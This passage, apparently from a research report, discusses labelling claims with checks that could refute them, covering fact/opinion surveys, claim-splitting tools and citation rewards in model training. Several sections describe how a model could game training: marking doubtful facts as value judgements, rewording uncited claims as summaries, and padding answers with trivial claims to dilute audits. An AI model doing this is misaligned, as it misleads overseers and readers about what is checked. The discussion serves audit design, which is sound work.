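Most statements without a decisive check have some part that could be refuted, so they are not pure value judgements. These further invented examples about the lanes show this.

| Type | Example | What a check could refute | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means-end advice | To cut injuries, the council should extend the lanes. | That an extension would cut injuries | Whether the cut is worth the money and road space |
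| Mixed sentence | It was reckless to approve the lanes without a safety study. | That no study existed | Whether approval without one was reckless |
| Report of an opinion | The mayor thinks the lanes are ugly. | That the mayor thinks so | Nothing, since the sentence doesn't claim that they are ugly |
| Prediction | Shops on Mill Street will earn less next year. | The whole claim, next year | Nothing, after the wait |
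| Causal claim | The lanes caused the fall in injuries. | That injuries fell more than on similar streets | Whether the streets were similar enough |
| Vague claim | Cycling has grown significantly. | That it has grown at all | How much growth is significant |
| Probability | The extension has a 70% chance of opening on time. | The forecaster's record over many forecasts | Whether 70% was right in this case |

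Advice on how to reach a goal is largely a causal claim if the sentence states the goal, but people easily mistake it for pure opinion. *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues, 2018), a Pew Research Center survey, classed as opinion the statement that a $15 minimum wage is essential for the health of the US economy. Economists could test much of this claim by comparing employment in places that did and didn't raise the wage, but they couldn't test which outcomes count as "health". "Should" can also refer to a rule, and then a document may settle the matter. For example, "The contractor should have finished by May" can be checked against the contract.

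When a claim reports someone's opinion, the label should make clear that the check covers only the attribution. The labelling rules for the 2025 CheckThat! competition for fact-checking software, quoted in *AI Wizards at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), count a third party's reported opinion as objective. That is reasonable, since anyone can look up what someone said. But a model could write "critics say the lanes have ruined local shops" and offer a check only on whether critics said it, and the reader could still come away believing that the shops are ruined.

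Researchers classify predictions differently. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, count "It will be sunny next Tuesday" as a statement of fact because people will be able to check it. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) gives a forecast that a trend will reverse within a month as an example of an objective sentence. However, Mitchell and colleagues treated the claim that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism as borderline. These choices are fairly easy to reconcile, since people can check the weather next Tuesday whatever happens, but can check a forecast about a policy's effects only if someone adopts the policy. A label for a conditional forecast should therefore include the condition and a note that the check may never become available.

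Vague claims can often be checked when the facts are extreme. In *Fact-opinion differentiation*, Mettler and Mondak (2024) reused a Pew statement that the Islamic State lost "a significant portion" of its territory in 2017. They now think the statement was borderline, because people can disagree about what is significant, but they still scored it as factual because the group had lost 95% of its territory by the end of that year. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), experts judging scientific claims tended to agree on those that were clearly testable or clearly vague, and to disagree on those with several possible readings. Both annotators rejected a claim that a certain kind of image-recognition model leads to "more accurate representations". Such a claim becomes testable once the writer adds what the model is more accurate than, and on which images.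 A writer who has to label the claim with a result that would refute it must supply those details.

Checking a probability requires a record of many forecasts. One failed forecast is weak evidence of an error, because a correct 70% forecast fails 30% of the time. If a model gives 100 independent events a 70% chance each, about 70 should happen, with a standard deviation of 4.6 (the square root of 100 × 0.7 × 0.3). If only 50 happen, the count is more than four standard deviations too low, and the model's probabilities are almost certainly wrong. The label should therefore point to the model's record on similar forecasts.

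### Splitting a mixed sentence

The sentence "It was reckless of the council to approve the lanes without a safety study" rests on factual premises, and negating it is a useful way to start finding them. "It was not reckless of the council to approve the lanes without a safety study" still implies that the council approved the lanes and that it had no safety study. Any premise that survives the negation is assumed rather than argued for. The minutes can refute the first premise, and a safety study from before the vote would refute the second.

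The next step is to find the value premise, the general judgement that would lead from those facts to the verdict. Here it might be "approving changes to busy roads without a safety study is reckless". Someone could accept both facts and reject this premise, perhaps because the council could remove the lanes within a day if they proved dangerous. How easily the lanes can be removed is another factual claim, so it gets its own check. The splitting can stop when the remaining disagreement would persist between people who agreed on all the facts. Only that remainder should be marked "no agreed check".

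Without the split, two readers may label different halves of the same sentence. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had pairs of students mark evaluative sentences in TED talks. One speaker says that biologists get furious with him because there is "absolutely no evidence" yet of life beyond Earth. One student labelled only the fury, and the other labelled only "absolutely". The researchers suggest dividing such sentences into clauses before labelling. Labelling by check would also require separating the claim about evidence, which a discovery could refute.

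### How well people sort statements

In early 2018, Mitchell and colleagues showed 5,035 American adults five factual statements and five opinions. They asked people to class a statement as factual if evidence could prove or disprove it, whether or not it was accurate. Only 26% classed all five factual statements correctly, and 35% classed all five opinions correctly. Most people got at least three of the five right in each set (72% for factual statements and 78% for opinions), but someone tossing a coin would do that half the time.

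Mettler and Mondak put the same ten statements and two new ones to 2,500 people in 2019. The average score was 59.9% on all twelve and 64.6% on the original ten, compared with 69.3% in the Pew survey. 45.7% of respondents got six or fewer of the twelve right, which is no better than guessing. These figures probably exaggerate the confusion a little, because the answer key is debatable in places. For example, calling the minimum-wage statement factual counts as an error, but someone who does so has noticed that the statement is partly a causal claim.

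The mistakes also follow people's beliefs. In the Pew survey, 89% of Democrats but only 63% of Republicans recognised "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as a factual statement. Democrats were also more likely to call the minimum-wage statement factual (37%, against 17% of Republicans). People who called a factual statement an opinion mostly disagreed with it. Mettler and Mondak found that respondents with more education and civic knowledge made fewer haphazard errors but about as many partisan ones, so using well-informed auditors would not be enough to remove the bias. Some partisan errors may be insincere, and *Less Partisan but No More Competent* (Graham and Yair, 2024) examines whether people knowingly give wrong answers to make a political point.

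Mettler and Mondak's most telling survey result for check labels concerns the statement that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old. The statement is wrong but plainly factual, yet only 26% of respondents classed it as a statement of fact. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many respondents thought the claim mistaken but felt that people were entitled to their opinion. Others may have taken "statement of fact" to mean "true statement", despite the instructions. Either way, respondents left a false claim out of the category of claims that evidence could refute.

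A larger collection shows that whether a statement is a value judgement and whether anyone can check it are separate questions. Nguyen and colleagues used 4,407 everyday statements that crowd workers had labelled. The workers classed 1,602 as fact and 2,805 as opinion. They also classed 3,191 as normative, meaning that the statement conveys a judgement, belief, value or convention, and 1,216 as describing how the world is. The facts and the normative statements add up to 4,793, which is 386 more than the total, so at least 386 statements must be both. Some are probably statements about conventions, such as what people wear to the office, which anyone can check by looking. A model that marked every normative sentence "no agreed check" would wrongly exempt such statements.

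Agreement with a statement is not a good substitute for a check either, because people can nearly all agree on a proverb but disagree about a date. In the same study, facts scored only 9.38 points higher than opinions on a 100-point measure of how widely people share a belief and know that others share it.

Training doesn't guarantee consistent labels. Imamovic and colleagues had 24 students label talks in eleven subjects after a semester learning a theory of evaluative language. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. When pairs of students judged whether a sentence was evaluative at all, their agreement was 0.51 or higher in education, entertainment, politics and technology, but much lower in history and psychology. None of the students was a native English speaker, and they didn't discuss their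 disagreements, but even those with excellent English disagreed about sentences as short as "We have knowledge." On entertainment talks, the students agreed well with each other but poorly with an experienced linguist, so two raters who agree may share the same mistake.

### How well models sort statements

Current models only partly match expert judgement. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on 3,575 news sentences, each labelled by five expert annotators. Without extra time to reason, the models gave a probability for each of three categories (factual, mixed and writer's opinion). The researchers compared these answers with the experts' votes using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. When they kept only the category a model rated most likely, the average divergence was between 0.259 and 0.303. Keeping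 all three probabilities roughly halved it, to between 0.130 and 0.162. Part of the larger gap comes from disagreement among the experts, because a single category can't match a split vote.

When a model was more confident that a sentence was factual, or that it was opinion, more of the experts tended to agree. Its confidence that a sentence was "mixed" was unrelated to their votes. A model could therefore usefully report its confidence that a claim has no check, but it should split a mixed sentence rather than just label it mixed.

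Purpose-built programs usually make a simpler distinction, between subjective and objective sentences. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool for journalists that highlights subjective sentences. Its classifier has an F1 score of 0.78 in English, 0.87 in Turkish and 0.74 in German. F1 is high only if a program finds most of the target sentences with few false alarms. With detailed instructions, one small Qwen model scored 0.79 at separating evaluative sentences from others in the TED talks, measured against the experienced linguist's labels.

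None of these scores measures exactly whether a claim has a check that could refute it. *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) notes that subjective sentences commonly include emotional terms, irony and exaggeration as well as value judgements. "Those wretched lanes opened on Monday" is subjective in that sense, but a record of the opening date could refute it. Subjectivity is also a matter of degree. In the pilot for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two linguistics students rated 60 texts on a continuous scale, which they found easy to use. They placed opinion pieces towards the subjective end, while stories from one of the news sites varied widely. A continuous scale works for rating whole articles, but an overseer deciding whether to run a check needs to know which claims in the article have one.

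A claim's wording is an especially poor guide to whether it can be checked. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, collected 61,514 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged, and used language models to remove any that were too unclear to verify. GPT-3.5 Turbo then classed 60% of the remaining claims as "expressed as opinion". The researchers reviewed 50 of its classifications by hand and agreed with 48. So about 37,000 claims sounded like opinions even though fact-checkers had found a way to check them. If a model learned to mark such claims as value judgements, most readers would wrongly think it was correct.

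### How a model could misuse the mark

Penalties for failed checks give a model an incentive to mark doubtful facts as value judgements. The training rule in *Think Through Uncertainty* shows how strong that incentive could be. Under this rule, a correct claim earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and an incorrect one earns −0.6. A claim that is right with probability *p* earns *p* − 0.6 on average, so the model does best to leave out anything it considers less than 60% likely.

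If a trainer adds a mark for value judgements and gives marked claims zero reward, the model can keep its doubtful claims in the answer by marking them as judgements, without losing any reward. If a judge also gives each marked claim 0.1 for being helpful, marking a claim earns more reward than leaving it unmarked whenever *p* − 0.6 is less than 0.1, so the model would mark every claim it considers less than 70% likely. Training that rewards citations has a similar weakness if it exempts sentences that need no source.

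*Think Through Uncertainty* avoids this problem by excluding value judgements. If an automated grader finds that the claims in an answer are not verifiable enough, the whole answer gets a reward of −1. VeriScore, the program that checks the claims, extracts only statements it classes as verifiable. This is sensible for short biographies, but a model trained this way could not advise the council. The paper also describes a similar shortcut. When one reward covers both accuracy and stated confidence, the easiest way for the model to raise it is to report high confidence in everything. With an exempting mark, the model could instead call everything a judgement.

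The trainer therefore has to audit marked claims, but asking an auditor to sort fact from opinion works badly. Suppose that 10% of the marks are misuses and that the auditor is right 70% of the time, roughly the average in the Pew survey. Out of 1,000 marked claims, the auditor would catch 70 of the 100 misuses but also object to 270 of the 900 correct marks. Only about one objection in five would be right, so penalties based on them would mostly punish correct marks.

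A better rule lets an auditor overturn a "no decisive check" mark only by naming a check that could refute the claim. The auditor could say, for example, that police records would contradict the claim if it were false, which a second person can confirm. An impression that the claim sounds factual is not enough. The model should be penalized for a wrong mark even if the claim turns out to be true. Otherwise it could put this mark on doubtful claims and be penalized only for those that prove false.

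The auditor can also test, across many claims, whether the model wrongly marks false claims as value judgements more often than true ones. Whether a claim has a check doesn't depend on whether it is true, so an honest model should make this mistake about equally often on both. The auditor draws claims at random from the model's answers, keeps those with a workable check whether or not the model marked them, and runs the checks. Suppose 300 prove true and 100 prove false, and the model had marked 5% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones as value judgements. The gap of 15 percentage points is about 3.6 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It could still arise without dishonesty, because vague claims may be both more often false and more often marked, so the auditor should compare claims of similar precision. The test also can't reveal errors in which the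 model is highly confident, since it has no incentive to hide them.

Partisan errors need a different test, because a model may learn them from the people who rate its answers. An auditor can change which side a claim favours, for example by replacing "unemployment rose under the Democrats" with "unemployment rose under the Republicans", and see whether the mark changes. The mark should stay the same, because both versions have the same check.

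If the penalties for wrongly labelling a claim as having no decisive check are too heavy, the model will start attaching checks to value judgements. For "the council should extend the lanes", it might name an opinion poll. A poll can show that most residents want the extension, but people who think the majority is wrong would not accept it as settling what the council should do. The auditor should reject that label too, and the trainer should penalise it, or the model will learn that it is safer to name any check than to name none.

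## Measurement studies of splitting text into claims

The audit calculations started from an answer already split into 40 claims. How the text is split affects how many claims there are, how many of them are false and what each check can reveal. Since 2023, researchers have built programs that split texts into claims, mostly to measure how often language models get facts wrong. These programs usually work on text that another model wrote. A model that writes check labels would split its own text, which makes some of the work easier but gives the model new ways to cheat.

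### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a report on the cycle lanes says, "They opened in May 2023, a triumph of planning, and yearly injuries then fell to 205." Most programs process such a sentence in five steps, though some restore the context before they split it into claims.

| Step | What happens to the sentence |
|---|---|
| Select what can be checked | The program drops "a triumph of planning", which is a value judgement |
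| Split | "They opened in May 2023" and "Yearly injuries fell to 205" |
| Restore missing context | "The city's cycle lanes opened in May 2023" and "Yearly injuries on the streets with cycle lanes fell to 205" |
| Retrieve evidence | A search for each claim finds the council's announcement and the police collision records |
| Judge | A language model compares each claim with its evidence and calls it supported, contradicted or inconclusive |

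The split has already lost something. The word "then" hinted that the lanes had caused the fall, and neither claim mentions it.

Current programs follow fairly strict rules about what they may change. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of the AI summaries Google shows with its search results, requires its extractor to produce only claims that follow from the text, and to keep vague statements vague or leave them out. For example, if the text says a vote will happen "next month" without identifying the month, the extractor must not name one.

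### What each method changed

*FActScore* (2023) set the pattern for later studies by breaking a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculating the share that a chosen source supports. It is best known for checking biographies against Wikipedia. *OpenFActScore* (2025) points out that the score treats every fact as equally important. Facts are rarely equally important to an overseer. The score also ignores what a text leaves out, so a model can raise it by writing less.

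In 2024, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) replaced Wikipedia with Google searches. *HalluLens* (2025) describes this as a way to keep the evidence current. SAFE's score, F1@K, also penalizes short answers. The researcher chooses a number *K* of supported facts that a full answer should contain. Precision is the share of the answer's facts that the evidence supports, recall is the number of supported facts divided by *K* (up to a maximum of 1), and the score is

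2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With *K* = 20, an answer with 10 facts, all supported, scores 0.67, while an answer with 25 facts, 20 of them supported, scores 0.89. That may be a fair way to compare models, but an overseer still has to find the five unsupported facts in the longer answer.

Both methods try to check everything. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) report in *VERISCORE* that SAFE, given an explanation of why beetroot is red, extracted the claim that a pigment "is like a superhero cape". Their program, VeriScore, extracts only claims about a single event or state that an outside source could confirm or refute, along with any details of time and place they need. It reads the neighbouring sentences so it can replace "they" with a name. Three raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgements.

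VeriScore also saves time and money by avoiding the separate steps SAFE used to repair unclear references and discard irrelevant claims. For every 100 claims, using GPT-4 in 2024, those steps took 35 minutes when run one after another, and their instructions alone cost about $1.70. Neither figure includes search.

Claims that are verifiable in principle can still be hard to verify. When annotators compared 320 of VeriScore's claims with search results, they found support for only 55%. All three annotators agreed on 41 claims, and 15 of those were inconclusive. Some were too general, such as a claim that "a systematic review" on nicotine appeared in a certain journal in 2019, without saying which review. In other cases, no search result addressed the connection between the parts of the claim. A check label would help with overly general claims, because the model would have to name the review.

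Microsoft's *Claimify* (2025) added a step to handle ambiguous sentences. One example sentence credits AI with advances in renewable energy and sustainable farming at two companies, which could mean that both companies made both advances or that each made one. Claimify checks whether the context resolves the ambiguity. If it doesn't, Claimify flags the sentence and extracts nothing from it. Microsoft reports that 99% of Claimify's claims follow from their source sentences, although its published examples include a doubtful one. From a statement that Afghanistan and Sudan had faced challenges similar to Libya's, Claimify extracted the claim that Afghanistan had faced challenges related to contaminated water.

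A labelling model can rewrite its own ambiguous sentences instead of skipping them. But it could also write a label for a safer claim than the one readers will take from the text. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes a splitter that changes a wrong birth date to the right one, so the claim passes its check while the text stays wrong. Software could catch the most obvious cases by comparing the names, dates and numbers in each label with those in the sentence.

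### Accuracy and training in 2026

The scores from 2023 and 2024 come from models that are now obsolete, and splitting has become very accurate on plain factual prose. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to split answers about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. Of these, 409 matched what the answer said and 13 needed more context to make sense. Another 3 claims were missing from the lists. The researchers did not check in this test whether the claims were true. In the main experiments, Wikipedia failed to support about 28% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies.

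Claims are harder to extract from messier text, at least for small models. *Peerify* (2026) extracts factual claims from peer reviews, which also contain questions, recommendations and opinions. A small Qwen model had an F1 score of 0.707, compared with 0.915 for GPT-5-mini. The small model's precision was 0.889, so its F1 score implies that it missed about 40% of the claims. *Peerify* still used the small model because extraction handles a large volume of text and the better models would have run into cost and rate limits.

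These results matter for training because a trainer could run an independent splitter on a model's answer to find claims the model left unlabelled. That would work well with a splitter that misses 3 claims in 400, but with one that misses 40%, a model could leave many doubtful claims unlabelled without the trainer detecting them.

Researchers have also begun to train splitters with reinforcement learning. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters, using a reward with three equal parts. The first part was for correct formatting. The second was higher if a separate verifier, reading the split claims, reached the right verdict on the original text. The third came from an LLM judge that compared each claim with a checklist, including whether the claim kept its qualifiers and added nothing.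 Over six test settings, verdicts based on the trained model's claims had an average F1 score of 71.75%, with supported and unsupported texts weighted equally. A model fifty times as large, given the same instructions but no special training, reached 71.07%.

The number of claims matters as well as their wording. The instructions from *FActScore* produced an average of 22.9 claims per text and an F1 score of 65.51%. DyDecomp, an earlier trained splitter, produced 1.7 claims and scored 65.91%, while the new model produced 8.1. Each claim needs its own search and verdict, so the *FActScore* instructions require nearly three times as many searches and verdicts as the new model and give worse results.

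None of the splitters made long answers easy to verify. On long answers from Microsoft's Copilot, the verifier caught only 8% of the unsupported answers when it checked DyDecomp's few large claims. With the new splitter, it caught 50% but accepted only 61% of the supported answers, which is not much better than chance.

The reward can also push a splitter towards claims of the wrong size. When Magomere and colleagues rewarded only formatting and the verifier's verdicts, the model learned to write fewer, larger claims. Its F1 score on a dataset unlike its training data was 64.94%, below the 68.57% it scored without training. Huang's reward probably has the opposite bias. It adds scores for completeness and correctness to a measure of how varied the claims are. Neither score can exceed 1, but the variety of *n* claims that don't overlap is log *n*. With natural logarithms, going from 4 claims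 to 16 adds 1.39, which is more than the maximum completeness score. Anyone training a model to write labels will therefore need to check that the reward doesn't simply favour more labels or fewer.

### Claims that are too small

A claim can change meaning when it loses its context. One of Microsoft's examples is a sentence about how the World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers when member countries failed to meet their obligations. If a splitter keeps only "The World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers", a fact-checker will probably call it false, because the organization is known for reducing them. In another example, the United Nations found that contaminated water had made residents of a Libyan city ill. A simple prompt split this into two claims, that the UN had found contaminated water and that the water had made people ill. The first misstates what the UN found,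 and the second presents the UN's finding as an established fact.

Very small claims can also be trivially true. SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" and "Longwood House is a place". Such claims inflate a score based on the share of supported facts. If two of an answer's four real claims are false, it scores 50%, but adding four trivial claims raises the score to 75%. Trivial claims would also make an overseer's random checks less likely to find false ones. If the model adds 40 trivial claims to the earlier list of 40, the chance that ten checks miss both false claims rises from 56% to 76%.

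Small claims can be harder to test, too. Bouchard and colleagues tried one method that turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question several times and treats inconsistent answers as a sign of error. The claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She was also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the model can give a different correct answer each time and look unreliable. The original sentence listed all five professions, and a question asking for the whole list has only one correct answer.

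The size of the unit changes how accurate a text appears. In the same study, Wikipedia supported 72% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies but only 46% of the sentences, since one unsupported claim is enough to fail a sentence. With about five claims per sentence, only about 20% of the sentences would pass if errors were independent (0.72 to the fifth power), so errors probably cluster in certain sentences. An overseer who finds one false claim should therefore check the rest of that sentence next.

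It seems best to use one check label for everything a single look-up would settle. If the minutes record both the date of a vote and its result, one label can cover both. Otherwise there could easily be too many labels to read. In *DEER* (2025), a test of AI systems that write research reports, evaluators found 728 claims in two reports. With one label per claim, at a minute each, reading the labels would take about six hours per report. The evaluators also recorded where each claim's support was, which was sometimes a citation attached to another sentence or an earlier section. Claims that depend on the same citation could often share a label.

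### True claims that mislead together

Checking claims one by one can miss a false impression that they create together, however well a program splits the text. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test of this called MontageLie. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. The misleading version includes only real events but puts the outing with John first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

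The researchers took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, divided each into events and had GPT-4o-mini write new stories with the events in a different order. They then measured how often an evaluator gave a true summary a higher score than a rearranged one, where 50% is chance. Scoring atomic facts with *FActScore* gave 50.45%, and having GPT-4o-mini read the whole text at once gave 64.23%. The researchers' own method, DoveScore, checks the facts and then compares the order of events with the source. It reached 65.25%, but dropped to 57.87% when only 5 to 15% of the pairs of events were out of order.

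Today's best models would probably do better at reading the whole text, but they would hardly improve the result for atomic facts, because the split removes the order before any model judges the facts.

MontageLie's stories present events in a false order, but a text can also mislead without any false statement. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) studied this problem with 160 scenarios, such as a family choosing health insurance, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against it. It tested 12 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4. Each configuration summarized a scenario's six facts twice, once as neutral advice and once for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The instructions never asked the model to mislead.

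The summaries written for a goal still included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones. But in pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the favourable one came first about 11 percentage points more often than in the neutral summaries. The wording also shifted towards the goal in all 12 configurations. In the insurance example, a yearly limit of $8,900 on the family's costs became "just $8,900", and the plan's refusal to cover care outside its network, except in listed emergencies, became an "emergency safety net". The only change that would fail a claim-by-claim check was an added claim, not among the six facts, that this rule kept premiums low.

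A small Qwen model judged the wording. Its judgments matched a human audit on 79 of 100 examples, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Two human annotators still noticed a difference when they compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was written for a goal. They judged that summary more misleading in 56% of the pairs with the highest distortion scores and 14% of those with the lowest. Models that reasoned before answering were not consistently fairer.

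### Labels for links and omissions

A label could cover the link between two claims as well as the claims themselves. In the sentence about the cycle lanes, the model would treat "then" as a separate claim that injuries fell after the lanes opened and because of them. The label would name the comparison with similar streets that have no lanes. Magomere and colleagues already have their model list causal, temporal and other relations before it splits a sentence, so that the claims preserve them.

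Labelling every link would be impractical, since 40 claims form 780 pairs. The model could instead label the links that it states or clearly implies, and an opponent could object to any that it left out. For MontageLie's story about Amy, the model would state in its label that the outing came before the violence, and an overseer could check that against the book. But a deceptive model would probably leave such a link implicit, so the opponent would have to find many of these links.

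Microsoft's *VeriTrail* (2026) shows how software can trace some of these links. For systems that write several intermediate texts before the final answer, it follows each claim back through those texts to the original source. In one example, according to one intermediate text, problems with repairing electric-car batteries "may" contribute to slow car sales. According to another, such problems affect the electric-car market in China. The final answer combined these into a claim that repair problems contribute to slow car sales in China. VeriTrail found that the earlier texts did not fully support this claim and traced the error to the last step. The method only works if the system keeps its intermediate texts.

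Omissions are harder to label, because the label has to describe something that isn't in the text. One possible label is "This report mentions every street in the police records where injuries rose." Unlike most of the claims about the lanes, this one is universal, so by Popper's argument a single missing street refutes it. "Nothing important is missing" would be much weaker, because the model could dismiss any omission as unimportant.

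A label of this kind needs a complete record to compare with. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) has one, because it tests summaries of motor races against telemetry, the data the cars transmit. It can therefore measure what share of the recorded facts a summary states, and give a low score to an accurate summary that omits most of them. Few reports on public policy have such a record. The model could at least list the records it searched, so that an overseer or an opponent knows where to look for missing facts. JANUS probably understates how often omission occurs in practice, since including six supplied facts is much easier than choosing fairly among hundreds.

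Neither kind of label would handle a phrase like "just $8,900". There is no agreed way to check whether the amount is small, and a program that selects only verifiable content would delete "just". A labelling model should keep such words and mark them as judgements. A trainer could also borrow JANUS's design by asking the model for a neutral version of the same answer, then penalizing the model if the order or wording of the original favours one side. The penalty should not depend on whether the claims are true, since in these cases they usually are.

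## Training experiments with source citations

A label that points to a single look-up is close to an ordinary citation. Researchers have trained models to write citations since 2021, much longer than they have trained them to write any other kind of check label. An overseer can see from a citation where to look, but not what result would refute the claim.

### Early systems trained on human ratings

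OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and quoted pages in its answers. Human raters compared pairs of answers, partly on whether the quotations supported the claims, and a second model learned to predict their choices. OpenAI used those predictions as a reward in training and to pick the best of 64 answers to each question. Raters preferred the picked answers 56% of the time over answers by the people who had demonstrated the task, and 69% of the time over the top-voted answers on Reddit.

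DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) also learned from raters' preferences, but had to back each answer with a word-for-word quotation. Raters judged its answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations. When it declined to answer the third of the questions it was least sure of, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. Its developers warned that a supported claim may still be false. For example, GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, and quoted the company's slogan as support.

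### A current citation reward, part by part

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so recent experiments mostly use an LLM judge. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to research a question and write a long report with citations. The main reward is based on how well the report's content meets a list of criteria for each question, and a separate reward is based on the quality of the citations.

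To calculate the citation reward, software splits the report into claims and notes which of the retrieved snippets each claim cites. It then tests whether the citations resolve, meaning that each identifier belongs to a snippet the model really retrieved:

*V* = (cited identifiers that resolve) / (all cited identifiers)

If the report cites nothing, *V* is 0. This test catches invented references, but it cannot show whether the model relied on the snippets it cites.

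Next, the judge (GPT-4.1-mini) gives each claim two grades. The first is recall, *r*. For a claim with a citation, *r* is 1 if the cited snippets fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. For a claim without a citation, the judge decides whether it needs one, and *r* is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. The second grade is precision, *p*, which is 1 if the cited snippets are relevant and 0 if they aren't. Claims without citations automatically get *p* = 1. The score for each claim is

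*f* = 2*rp* / (*r* + *p*)

or 0 if both grades are 0, and the reward for the whole report is

0.6 × (average *f*) + 0.4 × *V*

If a report's only citation resolves, *V* equals 1, so the report can earn 40% of the reward even if that citation supports none of its claims. The judge also reads all the snippets for a claim together, so adding irrelevant snippets to one that supports the claim probably doesn't lower the reward.

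### Claims that need no citation

The rule for uncited claims has a side effect that matters for check labels. Suppose the model's report on the invented cycle lanes consists of these five sentences.

| Sentence | Citation | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The council approved the lanes on 14 March 2023. | The minutes, which support it | 1 |
| Injuries fell from 250 to 205 in a year. | Police records, which support it | 1 |
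| An extension would cost two million euros. | The council's estimate, which supports it | 1 |
| The lanes caused the fall in injuries. | Police records, which give only the counts | 0 |
| We now turn to the council's options. | None needed | 1 |

The average recall is 0.8. Suppose the model replaces the fourth sentence with "In short, the lanes have made these streets safer" and removes the citation. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) adapted this reward for their own model in *DEEPRUBRIC*. They instruct the judge to require a citation for a concrete factual claim but not for a summary of claims already cited. The new sentence looks like a summary. If the judge accepts it as one, the average recall rises to 1.0, although readers will still conclude that the lanes reduced injuries. If every citation resolves and the other snippets are relevant, the full reward rises from 0.88 to 1.

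The model could earn the same reward by finding a study that supports the causal claim or by deleting the claim. Both would improve the report, but rewording is easier than finding a study and, unlike deletion, keeps the claim in the text. The model could also raise the average by adding sentences that need no citation, just as trivial claims inflate a factuality score.

A "no check exists" label would create the same exemption, and the model would no longer have to find wording that gets past the judge. Changing how exempt claims count doesn't solve the problem. If the trainer leaves them out of the average, rewording raises the score from 3 out of 4 to 3 out of 3. If each exempt claim earns a credit of *v*, rewording raises the total from 3 + *v* to 3 + 2*v*, so the model gains unless *v* is zero. A credit of zero would penalize every transition and honest value judgement. The trainer therefore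 still needs auditors who can overturn the label by naming a check.

### What happened during training

Both models improved their citations. The table shows their scores on a benchmark of scientific questions. Coverage is the share of the expected content that a report includes, and relevance measures whether the report keeps to the question.

| Model and stage | Citation precision | Citation recall | Coverage | Relevance |
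|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, before reinforcement learning | 65.3 | 51.6 | 81.4 | 91.0 |
| DR Tulu, 1,000 steps | 90.6 | 76.1 | 84.8 | 95.4 |
| DR Tulu, 1,900 steps | 88.6 | 73.7 | 89.6 | 95.4 |
| DR Tulu, final model (4,000 steps) | 90.5 | 71.6 | 92.4 | 98.8 |
| DeepRubric, before reinforcement learning | 83.9 | 61.4 | 78.4 | 94.2 |
| DeepRubric, 140 steps | 91.5 | 72.2 | 86.4 | 94.0 |

Shao and colleagues turned off the citation reward after 650 steps because it had stopped improving the model and the judge was greatly slowing training. Each step involved 256 reports. If these had about 36 citations each, as the finished model's reports on this benchmark do, the judge would have given more than 18,000 grades per step for the cited claims alone.

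To see whether the reward still mattered, the researchers continued training from step 650 with and without it. At step 1,300, the average score over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. The citations later got worse, so the researchers switched the reward back on for the last 650 steps. The table shows part of this decline between steps 1,000 and 1,900, while coverage continued to rise. By the end, precision had returned to its earlier level, but recall had fallen further. A model trained to write check labels may also write worse ones once the trainer stops grading them, so the trainer should expect to keep grading, at least from time to time.

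Neither coverage nor relevance measures whether the report is true. DR Tulu's accuracy on short questions with known answers rose from 58.0% before reinforcement learning to 61.3% after it, so citation quality and answer accuracy rose together. The citation reward was probably not the main reason, since the model improved about as much without it after step 650.

DeepRubric, by Zhu and colleagues, got a similar result with far less computing. It starts with documents, whereas developers usually start with a question and ask a model what a good answer should contain. It divides a topic into smaller questions that the documents can answer, then writes both the research question and the grading criteria from them. Citations make up 20% of the total reward. Part of the citation reward depends on appearance, because a report earns slightly more if it cites at least six different sources and spreads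 them evenly through the text. Citations and coverage improved together, but relevance stayed flat. The results provide little evidence about accuracy because the three benchmarks grade long reports against criteria instead of scoring short answers against a key.

### Rewarding citations only when the answer is right

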